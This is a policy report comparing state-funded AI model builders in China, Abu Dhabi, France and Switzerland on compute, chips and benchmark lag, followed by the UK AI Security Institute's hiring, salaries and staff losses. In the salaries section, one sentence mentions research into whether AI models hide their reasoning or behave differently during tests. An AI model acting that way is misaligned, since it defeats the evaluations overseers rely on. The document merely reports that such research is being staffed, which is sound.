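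Yuanjing has at least one named customer, the electronics manufacturer Luxshare, which uses it as a digital instructor that watches new workers and corrects their mistakes. People's Daily (2025) reports that training fell from two weeks to one, that labour costs fell by 50%, and that the company might gain 130 million yuan a year. At an assumed annual wage of 80,000 yuan, that gain would pay about 1,600 workers. Luxshare employs far more people, so the 50% probably refers to instructors and not to the whole workforce. The example shows that a factory has used the model, but not that another model would have done the job less well or that China Unicom trained Yuanjing from scratch.

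### Training entirely on Chinese chips

In 2024, China Telecom announced that it had trained TeleChat2-115B and an unnamed model with 1 trillion parameters on tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. It called this "total self-sufficiency" in training language models. According to Jiang, in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters*, the company didn't name the chips behind the larger model. TeleAI's page, *星辰语义大模型 TeleChat2*, says the whole TeleChat2 family was trained with Chinese-made chips and software.

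The TeleChat2 technical report makes the claim believable because it describes problems that a company wanting only to advertise Chinese chips would have had little reason to publish. Wang and colleagues trained the models at a China Telecom computing centre in Shanghai, using Ascend chips and Huawei's MindSpore software. The chips reached 34–36% of their theoretical speed. The report lists 184 hardware failures, including 36 in the optical modules that connect machines and 33 in the chips' fast memory. The core hardware failed once every four days on average, and the longest uninterrupted stretch of training lasted 12 days. Engineers struggled to interpret error codes and to find the machine where a fault had started.

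The amount of computation supports the same conclusion. Training Tele-FLM took about two months on 896 Nvidia chips. TeleChat2-115B needed 11 times as many operations, so training it on the same cluster would have taken nearly two years. China Telecom may have had more Nvidia chips than it disclosed, but the ones in its published reports weren't enough to train TeleChat2.

Training TeleChat3 required changes to the built-in software of Huawei's Ascend chips. The chips save power by slowing down when they appear idle, and the many short calculations that a mixture-of-experts model sends to its experts triggered this slowdown during training. Liu and colleagues changed the setting, which made training 25–30% faster on 4,096 chips. Of the 54 people who signed their report, 17 worked for Huawei. China Telecom evidently had close help from its supplier, which another state developer might not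 get.

A model trained entirely on Chinese chips may still depend on foreign technology. Before one large run, TeleAI's engineers compared results across different hardware platforms and found that the software applied one training setting inconsistently. If the other platform was Nvidia's, American chips still served as the reference. Wang and colleagues also had several large models solve mathematics problems and used their agreement to select training answers, so some of TeleChat2's knowledge may have come from models that other companies trained on Nvidia hardware. Chips designed in China may also contain parts made elsewhere.

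The publicity was less accurate than the technical reports. It referred to "tens of thousands" of chips, but the reported number for TeleChat2 was about 8,000. In January 2026, Huawei's software project MindSpore (2026) called TeleChat3-105B the first Chinese open-source model of its design and size with fully domestic training. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* broadened this claim, calling the models the first large mixture-of-experts models trained only on Chinese-designed chips. That can't be right, because Huawei had trained Pangu-Σ, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on Ascend chips in 2023.

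### Results against private models

Li and colleagues reported that Tele-FLM was about level with DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model in Chinese. DeepSeek was ahead a year later. Wang and colleagues reported that T1-115B, a version of TeleChat2 with extra training in reasoning, beat OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. Both OpenAI models dated from 2024, and T1-115B compared less favorably with Chinese models in the same report.

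| China Telecom model | Private model | Mathematics | Chinese questions (out of 10) | Following instructions | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-115B | DeepSeek R1 | 94.0 against 97.2 | 8.22 against 8.43 | 80.2 against 83.7 | 83.4 against 88.7 |
| TeleChat2.5-115B | DeepSeek V3 | 87.0 against 90.2 | 7.94 against 8.06 | 80.9 against 86.1 | 83.4 against 77.7 |
| T1-35B | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 90.0 against 93.0 | 7.93 against 8.27 | 78.3 against 85.9 | 80.1 against 86.8 |

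The private model wins 11 of the 12 comparisons, in tests that China Telecom ran itself. V3 came out in December 2024, and the European Open Source AI Index dates TeleChat2.5 to April 2025. China Telecom was therefore at least four months behind on three of the four tests.

A shortage of chips can't explain this gap, because TeleChat2-115B took about twice as much computation to train as V3, and TeleChat2.5 had further training. Who made the chips doesn't affect the result as long as they compute correctly. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design probably explains part of the difference, and better data or training methods may explain the rest. China Telecom later adopted a mixture of experts for TeleChat3, along with a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek had published.

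TeleChat3 trails leading American models on important benchmarks, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*. Crypto News Navigator names OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as one of the models ahead of it. The comparison is useful because the two models have similar numbers of parameters and OpenAI's came out five months earlier.

Low pay doesn't seem to have broken up the team. The Tele-FLM report from April 2024 lists ten China Telecom researchers. All ten also appear on the TeleChat2 report from July 2025, and eight on the TeleChat3 report from December 2025. This counts against the prediction that state developers quickly lose their experienced people, though private companies may never have made these researchers a large offer.

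Few outsiders seem to use the models. China Telecom's AI company claims more than 400,000 downloads in total, according to Longport, compared with 47 million for the Beijing academy by mid-2024. On the download site Hugging Face, TeleAI's page for TeleChat2.5-35B showed 47 downloads in a month. Chinese users often download from other sites, so the true number is probably higher. But developers have little reason to choose China Telecom's model, because Qwen3-32B is also free, slightly smaller and better on every test in the table.

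### Models for trains, oil and electricity

Industrial state firms have a clearer advantage when they build models for their own work. CRRC, China's largest train maker, has a model that predicts how air flows around a high-speed train. Designers test several hundred combinations of noses, roof equipment and other parts, and each conventional simulation takes about 24 hours. The company's vice president, Liu Ke'an, told People's Daily that the model takes about ten seconds and is about as accurate.

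CRRC's model isn't a language model, and DeepSeek and Alibaba would be unlikely to build it because CRRC has the designs and test results. Its speed is easier to believe than a claim about general intelligence, since an AI model that approximates a simulation does much less arithmetic than the simulation. Its accuracy matters more. Engineers would need to know how the model performs on shapes unlike those it was trained on, and this can't be judged from its average error.

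The oil company China National Petroleum has a model called Kunlun, and State Grid uses AI to plan its drones' routes. Both are among the more than 500 uses of AI that SASAC counts at central firms. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Implementation Opinions* set a target of at least five specialised models in the energy industry. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which SASAC also signed, call for industry models in manufacturing. A target of this kind rewards a company for having a model, even if an adapted version of DeepSeek would work just as well.

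### State firms that use DeepSeek

China Telecom was the first telecom operator to adopt DeepSeek, according to RCR Wireless. It is unclear how many other state firms now use DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. The total would depend on what counts as use, which could mean running one office chatbot on DeepSeek or running all of a company's customer service on it.

"Second-rate" would be a fairer description of the state firms' own models than "failed", so failure is probably not the reason for the adoption. China Telecom kept training its models after DeepSeek became available. It released TeleChat2.5 in April 2025 and TeleChat3 the following January, and it has since added a TeleChat3 model for programming. Political pressure could keep a failed project going, but TeleChat2.5 came fairly close to DeepSeek V3 on most of the published tests.

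The other explanation is that state firms are mainly operators and buyers of AI. An operator that rents out computing power earns money whichever model its customers run, so it has good reason to offer DeepSeek beside its own model. China Mobile's MoMA fits this business well. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) lists 12 important Chinese AI companies, and none is a telecom operator. It treats state champions in telecoms and energy as anchors that attract start-ups by offering them customers and places to use AI.

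Falling prices also favour buying. Suppose a firm spends *F* yuan building a model and would otherwise pay *p* yuan per million tokens for someone else's. Ignoring the cost of running its own model, it breaks even after *F*/*p* million tokens. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024 and that DeepSeek later cut V4-Pro's by 75%. The first cut multiplies the break-even volume by 100, and the second by four. Lin attributes such cuts to fierce competition between Chinese companies, which benefits state firms as customers.

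The second explanation fits most state firms better, although China Telecom is both a buyer and a real developer. Like China Mobile, it owns a small stake in DeepSeek, so it benefits financially when a competitor succeeds. The best evidence of TeleChat's value would be China Telecom's own departments choosing it when DeepSeek is available at the same price. That would show that TeleChat is useful for more than proving that Chinese chips work.

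## State-funded model builders with access to Nvidia chips: Abu Dhabi, France and Switzerland

China Telecom's engineers lost a lot of time to faults in Huawei's chips, and TeleChat might have been better if they had spent that time on the model. State-funded teams in France, Abu Dhabi and Switzerland worked with Nvidia chips, as most private developers do. If export controls are the main reason Chinese state labs trail, these teams should trail by much less.

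The comparison is flawed because American rules have also required licences for chip exports to dozens of countries besides China. Other governments may therefore have waited for chips or received fewer than they wanted, but these teams did get Nvidia hardware, some of it recent.

### BLOOM and the Jean Zay supercomputer

France let BigScience, a temporary collaboration of hundreds of researchers, use a government-funded supercomputer called Jean Zay. In 2022, the project spent three and a half months training a model called BLOOM on the machine. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3.

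If BigScience used as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, about 300 billion tokens, the usual formula gives

*C* ≈ 6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

This is almost the same as the total for GLM-130B, which Tsinghua's researchers trained that year on chips from the start-up Zhipu. So in 2022 a public computer could handle a training run about as large as one that a private start-up paid for, but OpenAI had done a run of about that size two years earlier.

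*BLOOM* (2022) describes the model's results as competitive and reports that they improved after further training on many kinds of task. The model's openness was more unusual. In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues list BigScience among the few organisations that released more than a model's parameters, and praise BLOOM for covering more languages than most models.

A collaboration like BigScience avoids the problem of public pay scales because the researchers can keep their existing jobs, but it has no permanent staff to build a second model. BigScience's researchers hoped their account would help others organise similar projects, but the best-known French developer to emerge since, Mistral AI, began in 2023 as a private company.

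### Falcon and rented chips

Abu Dhabi's government has a permanent lab, the Technology Innovation Institute. It is the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. In 2023 the institute released Falcon models with 7 billion, 40 billion and 180 billion parameters.

The institute didn't wait for a national supercomputer. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes how its researchers rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon's cloud business. The connections between the rented machines were limited, so the team wrote its own training software. Falcon-180B went through 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives

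*C* ≈ 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

At half their rated speed, 4,096 A100s would need about 68 days for this, or 6.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $13 million, roughly a seventh of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute each year. The true cost was higher because the team also had to pay for experiments and salaries, but a rich government could easily afford it.

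The Falcon team called this the largest openly documented training run. They ranked Falcon-180B ahead of Meta's Llama 2 and among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. Epoch AI's later scores put both Llama 2-70B and Claude 2 above Falcon-180B.

Falcon-180B was also hard to use. According to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), it needs at least 320 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of eight 40-gigabyte A100s. The institute trained it on about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla rule of 20. That rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running it. With the same compute, the institute could have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens, if it had enough good text, and far more people could have run it.

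The institute's later models were much smaller. Falcon 2 11B, released in May 2024, took about a tenth of Falcon-180B's compute. In October 2026 the institute launched three Arabic models. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) describes one of them, built for the dialect and culture of the Emirates, which has 7 billion parameters according to Aletihad News Center. Building it was a reasonable use of public money because few companies would make a model for one Gulf dialect, but it has little to do with frontier AI development.

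The institute therefore fell behind partly because it stopped training models on Falcon-180B's scale while companies continued. Budget cuts, departing staff or a change of aims could each explain why it stopped. The cause matters for a nationalised developer because a government can restore a budget more easily than it can rebuild a team.

### K2 Think and K2 Horizon

In September 2025 another state-funded body in Abu Dhabi, the Institute of Foundation Models at the AI university MBZUAI, released K2 Think. The model has only 32 billion parameters, but the developers' paper, *K2-Think* (2025), reports that it matched or beat much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek's V3.1. It was strongest in mathematics.

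The institute built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already been through the longest and most expensive stage of training. The institute then trained it on worked solutions with many steps and used extra computation when the model answered questions.

In 2026 the institute trained its own model of about the same size as K2 Think from scratch, on 21.9 trillion tokens. By the formula, this took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Falcon-180B took. Alibaba may have used more or less text for Qwen2.5, but K2 Think's developers clearly avoided a very large bill by starting from it. K2 Think is therefore good evidence that a state-funded team can improve a strong model, though it provides almost no evidence that such a team can make one. Starting from Qwen was still a sensible way to save public money, as long as Alibaba kept releasing its models.

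The 2026 model belongs to K2 Horizon, a family of six that the institute trained from scratch on Nvidia H200 chips and released in September. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23.6 billion of them for each token. Its main training run covered 15.1 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The main training runs for all six models come to about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice Falcon-180B's total.

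*K2-Horizon* (2026) compares the largest model with four open-weight models from around the same time, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K2 Horizon came first or second on most tests of programming and multi-step tasks. It scored 65.3 on one test of using software tools, ahead of all four models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It was weaker on expert-level science questions.

These results suggest that K2 Horizon is roughly six to ten months behind the frontier, if it is about as good as GLM-5.2. The AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind at hacking, and K2 Horizon came out two to three months after GLM-5.2. The estimate is loose because it mixes different skills and relies on tests that the institute ran itself. But K2 Horizon also scored well above the median for its class on the independent Artificial Analysis index, so it is clearly a competitive open model.

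The institute published K2 Horizon's data, code and intermediate versions along with the parameters. Its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that he wanted to show policymakers that a model can be both open and competitive, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Outsiders can use the published material to check how much the institute borrowed this time, for example in the synthetic text, about 10 trillion tokens that other models helped produce. If private companies made those models, K2 Horizon still depends partly on their work, though much less than K2 Think did.

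*Jais 3* (2026) presents a family of Arabic models that other developers built from K2 Horizon, raising its average score in Arabic by 9 to 35 points. The Abu Dhabi institute that made K2 Horizon had built on a private company's model in 2025, and a year later its own models were good enough for others to build on.

### Apertus and the Alps supercomputer

Switzerland used a public supercomputer, as France did, but had a more permanent team. Researchers at the federal institutes in Zurich and Lausanne worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and the national government funded and supported the project, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). In September 2025 they released Apertus in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

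The team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one used up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips at once, 38% of those in the Alps supercomputer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ the formula gives. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours.

Chinese state labs evidently aren't alone in losing weeks to hardware and software problems, since Nvidia's chips caused trouble too. A fault in Nvidia's driver slowed some processors unpredictably, another bug crashed whole machines, and the operating system sometimes took memory that the chips needed. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, performing about 300 trillion operations in that time. That was 31% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with the 34–36% China Telecom got from its Huawei chips. At 723 tokens a second, 4,096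 chips would finish training in 59 days without interruptions, but the team thought 90 days was more realistic.

The team also accepted strict limits on its data. It used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies. It also applied owners' January 2025 preferences to older copies of their sites. Filters removed personal information and toxic text, and a change to the training method stopped the model from memorising long passages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, and the team counted 1,811 languages in all.

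The table shows, as percentages, some of the results that Hernández-Cano and colleagues published at launch. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that also publishes its training data.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| General knowledge, many languages | 62.7 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 77.8 |
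| School mathematics | 77.6 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 94.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 36.3 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Programming, ten attempts | 73.0 | 86.7 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 78.6 | 86.0 | 90.8 |
| Common sense, many languages | 55.3 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 53.8 |

Apertus has the best score only on the last test. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 beats it on five of the seven tests. A lack of compute can't explain this. Meta would have had to train its model on about 140 trillion tokens, more than nine times as many as the Swiss team used, to use as much compute as Apertus.

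Much of the gap between Apertus and the small Llama arose late in training. Before the models were trained to answer questions as assistants, Apertus was slightly ahead in general knowledge, by 65.2 to 63.4. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had extra training on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which Apertus had not yet had. But Apertus was already well behind Meta's 70-billion-parameter model before assistant training.

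OLMo, like Apertus, comes with its training data. It has fewer than half as many parameters, yet it did better on most of the English tests, so publishing everything can't fully explain Apertus's weaker English results. The Swiss rules on respecting website owners' wishes may have hurt them more. Apertus did better than OLMo on both multilingual tests, unsurprisingly, since so much of its training was in languages other than English.

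Apertus, the Swiss model, has mixed results even on Swiss subjects. It translated Romansh, a small Swiss language, better than Llama 3.3 70B. But on the team's own quiz about Switzerland, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.2% before its assistant training, compared with 68.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 72.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A public lab can't assume it will lead on its own country's affairs just because companies care less about them.

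### The second version and its users

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). This is one person's judgement, but his company uses Apertus and had little reason to exaggerate the gap.

The team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, an eighth as many as the original run. The new version can process images and audio. It can also reason before answering, which raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report improvements on nearly every test but acknowledge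 that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

The two technical reports also show high turnover in the team. Of the 17 people in the first report's core team, eight are listed in any role for version 1.5, six of them still in the core team. The three project leaders stayed. By comparison, China Telecom kept eight of ten researchers over a longer period. University projects usually lose people when degrees and short contracts end, so the Swiss turnover isn't necessarily due to private job offers. A team that changes this quickly has to keep training newcomers.

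People do use Apertus. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Ibrahim it had four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate official documents because its migration office handles personal data in several languages. Liip, a Zurich software company, tested Apertus for a service that answers residents' questions but hadn't used it for clients, mainly because the model's answers strayed too often from the sources.

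The team has also found a partial substitute for customers. In September 2026 it arranged with Proton, a Swiss privacy company, to receive feedback volunteered by users of Proton's AI assistant (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

Apertus still doesn't compete with OpenAI's models, and its developers don't want it to. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim was trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations could build on. That choice partly explains the gap in the table.

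### How much export controls explain

The next table compares each project's largest model with a private one. The figures for BLOOM and Claude 2 are uncertain. The calculation for DeepSeek's V3 uses the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens given in *K2-Horizon*.

| State-funded model | Compute (operations) | Private model | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 3.2 × 10²³ | GLM-130B (chips from Zhipu), 2022 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
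| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Claude 2, July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Huawei's Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| K2 Horizon 375B, September 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The state-funded teams used between a little over half as much compute as these companies and about the same amount. But the private models in the table weren't the largest of their time, and these governments, despite having access to Nvidia chips, didn't use enough of them to match GPT-4's training run in 2022. The cluster that trained GPT-4 had the computing power of about 7,900 H100s. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second for 95 days, the run took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is seven times Falcon-180B's total, four times Apertus's and 12 times that of the largest K2 Horizon model.

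Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips with more compute than the Swiss team used on Nvidia's. Access to Nvidia chips is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a large training run, and how much a developer is willing to spend may matter more.

Chinese private developers help show how much export controls delay AI developers. The table below sorts the estimated lags behind American companies by chip access and ownership. The estimate for China Telecom is the sum of its lag behind DeepSeek V3, which is at least four months, and the average Chinese lag of seven months.

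| | Private developers | State-owned or state-funded developers |
|---|---|---|
| With Nvidia chips | None, by definition, for the leading American companies | Falcon-180B: at least 6 months; K2 Horizon: perhaps 6–10; Apertus 1.0: about 24 |
| Under export controls | About 7 months on average in China | China Telecom's TeleChat2.5: perhaps 11 or more |

If export controls were the main reason Chinese state labs lag, state-funded developers with Nvidia chips should be much closer to the frontier than China Telecom is. Falcon and K2 Horizon may be a few months closer, while Apertus is much further behind. The gap to the frontier is at least half a year in all three cases for which there is an estimate. Export controls probably add to the Chinese state labs' lag, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

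Public ownership can't explain all of the remaining lag. The Swiss team gave up useful data on principle and never aimed for the frontier. Falcon's developers may simply have chosen too large a model, as private developers did in those years. All three governments also spent far less than the leading American companies, and small countries have fewer researchers to hire. The estimates of these lags come from an index, a company's own tests against a rival and one engineer's opinion, so a difference of a few months between them means little.

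The two Abu Dhabi labs are a further reason for caution. Both depend on the same government and work in the same city, yet after 2023 one scaled back to small models while the other went on to train a competitive large one. State ownership can't explain that difference, so the labs' leadership, aims and budgets must matter a good deal. None of these governments paid for a training run on the scale of GPT-4's, so their records can't show whether a state lab with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips would catch up with the leading labs or waste the chips.

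## How the UK AI Security Institute hires and loses technical staff

Short university contracts make the turnover in the Swiss team hard to interpret. Britain's AI Security Institute is a better test of whether a government can hire and keep AI researchers, because it is part of the civil service, publishes its pay scales, and has some senior staff who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It doesn't build models, so its record is evidence only about staffing.

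### Competing on mission

The institute began in 2023 as a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join. AI companies paid far more and also offered prestige and the chance to learn from strong colleagues. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the taskforce wrote. The government therefore relied from the start on the effect that Besley and Ghatak modelled, in which people who share an employer's aims accept lower pay.

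Some well-qualified people did accept. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that it had tripled its research capacity in seven weeks and recruited Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI. Four months later, Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute had hired Geoffrey Irving, who led a team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of neuroscience at Oxford. Xander Davies, a younger computer scientist who had studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

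These hires are good evidence that a government can attract a few people who could get excellent private-sector jobs, but they don't show how many others turned it down.

### The one-week problem

In 2024 the institute took a hiring problem to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that makes sure government recruitment is fair and open. The people the institute wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). An open civil service competition is hard to complete in that time.

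An employer that delays by even a few weeks can lose many of its best candidates. Suppose that a strong candidate has a 20% chance each week of accepting another job, and an average one has a 10% chance. After 12 weeks, only 7% of the strong candidates and 28% of the average ones are still available. A slow employer would therefore hire weaker people even if its pay and interviews were as good as anyone's.

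The remedy was section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which lets the Commission exempt a civil service appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it or if the job belongs to a government employment scheme. Officials call this an appointment by exception. The science ministry, which then housed the institute, argued that the team had to start quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

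The Commission and the institute then piloted a new method called class approvals, which lets the institute recruit a small number of people without an open competition, as long as the type of job and the way it assesses candidates stay within agreed limits. Candidates still have to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission checks that the institute meets the conditions, and regular reports gave the Commission enough confidence to expand the pilot. It also raised the ministry's allowance of exceptions and has since extended the method to other organisations, which it doesn't name.

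The Commission calls this "earned autonomy". Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, makes a similar point in *Reflections on AISI*, the post announcing his departure. He thinks friction with the rest of government has in many ways fallen, because a team that turns its freedom into results tends to get more freedom. Both accounts come from people with a reason to be positive, but they agree that the institute won a small exemption from civil service rules and used it carefully, rather than getting a general exemption on its first day.

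Two conditions limit the institute's use of these appointments. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, so they may not suit a team that has to stay together for several generations of models. They are also supposed to be rare, and a developer that hired most of its staff this way would be using them more widely than intended.

How fast the institute now hires is unclear. The Commission doesn't give its current hiring time or say how many people it has recruited through class approvals. The Commission publishes exceptions only at Pay Band 2 (director) and above, so most researchers wouldn't appear on the list. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement listed six possible stages: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview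 and a final interview with senior leaders. Some candidates skip stages, but completing all six in a week would be difficult.

### Salaries by level

The institute pays its technical staff a technical allowance along with their base salary, and they can spend the allowance as they like. The table gives the figures from its *Expression of Interest* for cybersecurity specialists and engineers, which was still open in late November 2026. The last column applies the employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary.

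| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–34,150 | about £11,800 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–46,460 | about £14,100 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–51,835 | about £18,300 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–58,525 | about £22,200 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 | about £22,200 |

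The allowance makes up between 37% and 49% of total pay. It lets the government pay a researcher up to almost twice the base salary without raising the base for other officials. The need to raise other officials' pay too usually keeps public salaries close to the scale. These jobs are also outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff.

The pension is generous, worth another 15–18% of salary, but it doesn't cover the allowance. At level 7, a contribution of 28.97% on the whole salary, including the allowance, would be about £42,000, nearly twice the actual figure.

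Base salaries rose by 7–10% between the June and November advertisements, but the allowance fell by the full amount of the increase, so the totals stayed the same. A rise in base pay therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher earnings for staff on the allowance. A new recruit in November would take home no more than one in June, but would get an extra £1,070 to £1,480 a year in pension contributions.

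Salaries at the top of the scale are also not typical. In its June advertisement, the institute sought researchers with experience of large language models to study whether models can hide their reasoning or behave differently during tests. But it expected to hire at level 4, and at level 5 only for exceptional candidates, so a capable specialist would usually earn £85,000–95,000.

### Comparison with other employers

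The AI Security Institute pays well by public-sector standards. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000–115,000. That is about the same as level 5 at the AI Security Institute and well below level 7.

The pay gap with private labs in London is harder to measure, because shares matter as well as salaries. One hint comes from Resolution, a non-profit research organisation that recruits from the same small group of specialists. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promised pay well above what universities and non-profits offer, but conceded that it wouldn't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

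The institute's top salary of £145,000, about $200,000, is far below the pay of the top 1% of industry scientists whom Akcigit and colleagues studied. For less sought-after researchers, the gap may be small enough for the institute's other benefits to make up for it, including early access to new models, freedom from commercial pressure and opportunities to publish. If researchers would accept 25% less pay for the freedom to publish, as Stern found among biologists, a £145,000 job at the institute would be as attractive as a £193,000 private job without that freedom.

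In the hiring example with invented figures, a stronger sense of mission would let a lab fill its 200 posts at an even wider pay gap, up to about $320,000. At level 7, the lab could then compete with private offers of roughly $520,000.

### Nationality and vetting

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. This gives it access to most of the international labour market for AI researchers, which it would lose by hiring only UK citizens. Applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

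Security checks are more of an obstacle for people from abroad. Everyone must pass a criminal record check and a basic personnel check before starting, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. A researcher arriving from San Francisco could therefore get a visa and a job offer but not meet this preference. The highest clearance usually requires ten years of residence, although many of the institute's jobs don't need it.

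### From 23 researchers to more than 100

In February 2024 Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had 23 technical researchers and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May the team had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. According to Research Professional News, a parliamentary committee that month praised the team as "impressive and growing" and urged the next government to preserve the institute's power to recruit the people it needed.

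In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page reported over 100 technical staff, more than four times as many as 28 months earlier. That is a net gain of nearly three people a month. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, gives the whole institute roughly 100 employees, while the June advertisement for its director gave a total of about 200. The lower number probably counts only technical staff. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, describes growth from dozens to hundreds of staff over two years.

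The institute's growth is impressive for a civil service body, especially one that competes with companies for nearly every technical hire. Zhejiang Lab grew much faster, to more than 1,500 people in about three years, but it recruited across many fields.

It is less clear how many of the 100 came from leading private labs. The institute mentions alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and The Star adds people from the intelligence agencies and universities, but neither gives a share. The number from leading labs could be five or 50, and 50 would be much better evidence that a government can compete for experienced researchers.

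### The alignment team's new organisation

Irving left DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023 and started work the following April. About two years later he announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit. He called the institute his favourite job so far, agreed to stay on as an adviser, and asked experienced researchers to apply for his position.

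The non-profit launched in June 2026 as Sequent and soon renamed itself Resolution. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In its launch announcement, Resolution named two other founders from the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and said more of the team's researchers were joining. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn.

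The three people who left were 3% of the institute's 100 technical staff, but they included the chief scientist and all worked on alignment, so the institute may have lost a much larger share of its knowledge of that subject. The alignment team had also run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme.

In July, Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it their largest grant yet for technical AI safety. The guaranteed portion is $108 million, which is more than the institute's annual budget of roughly $90 million. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

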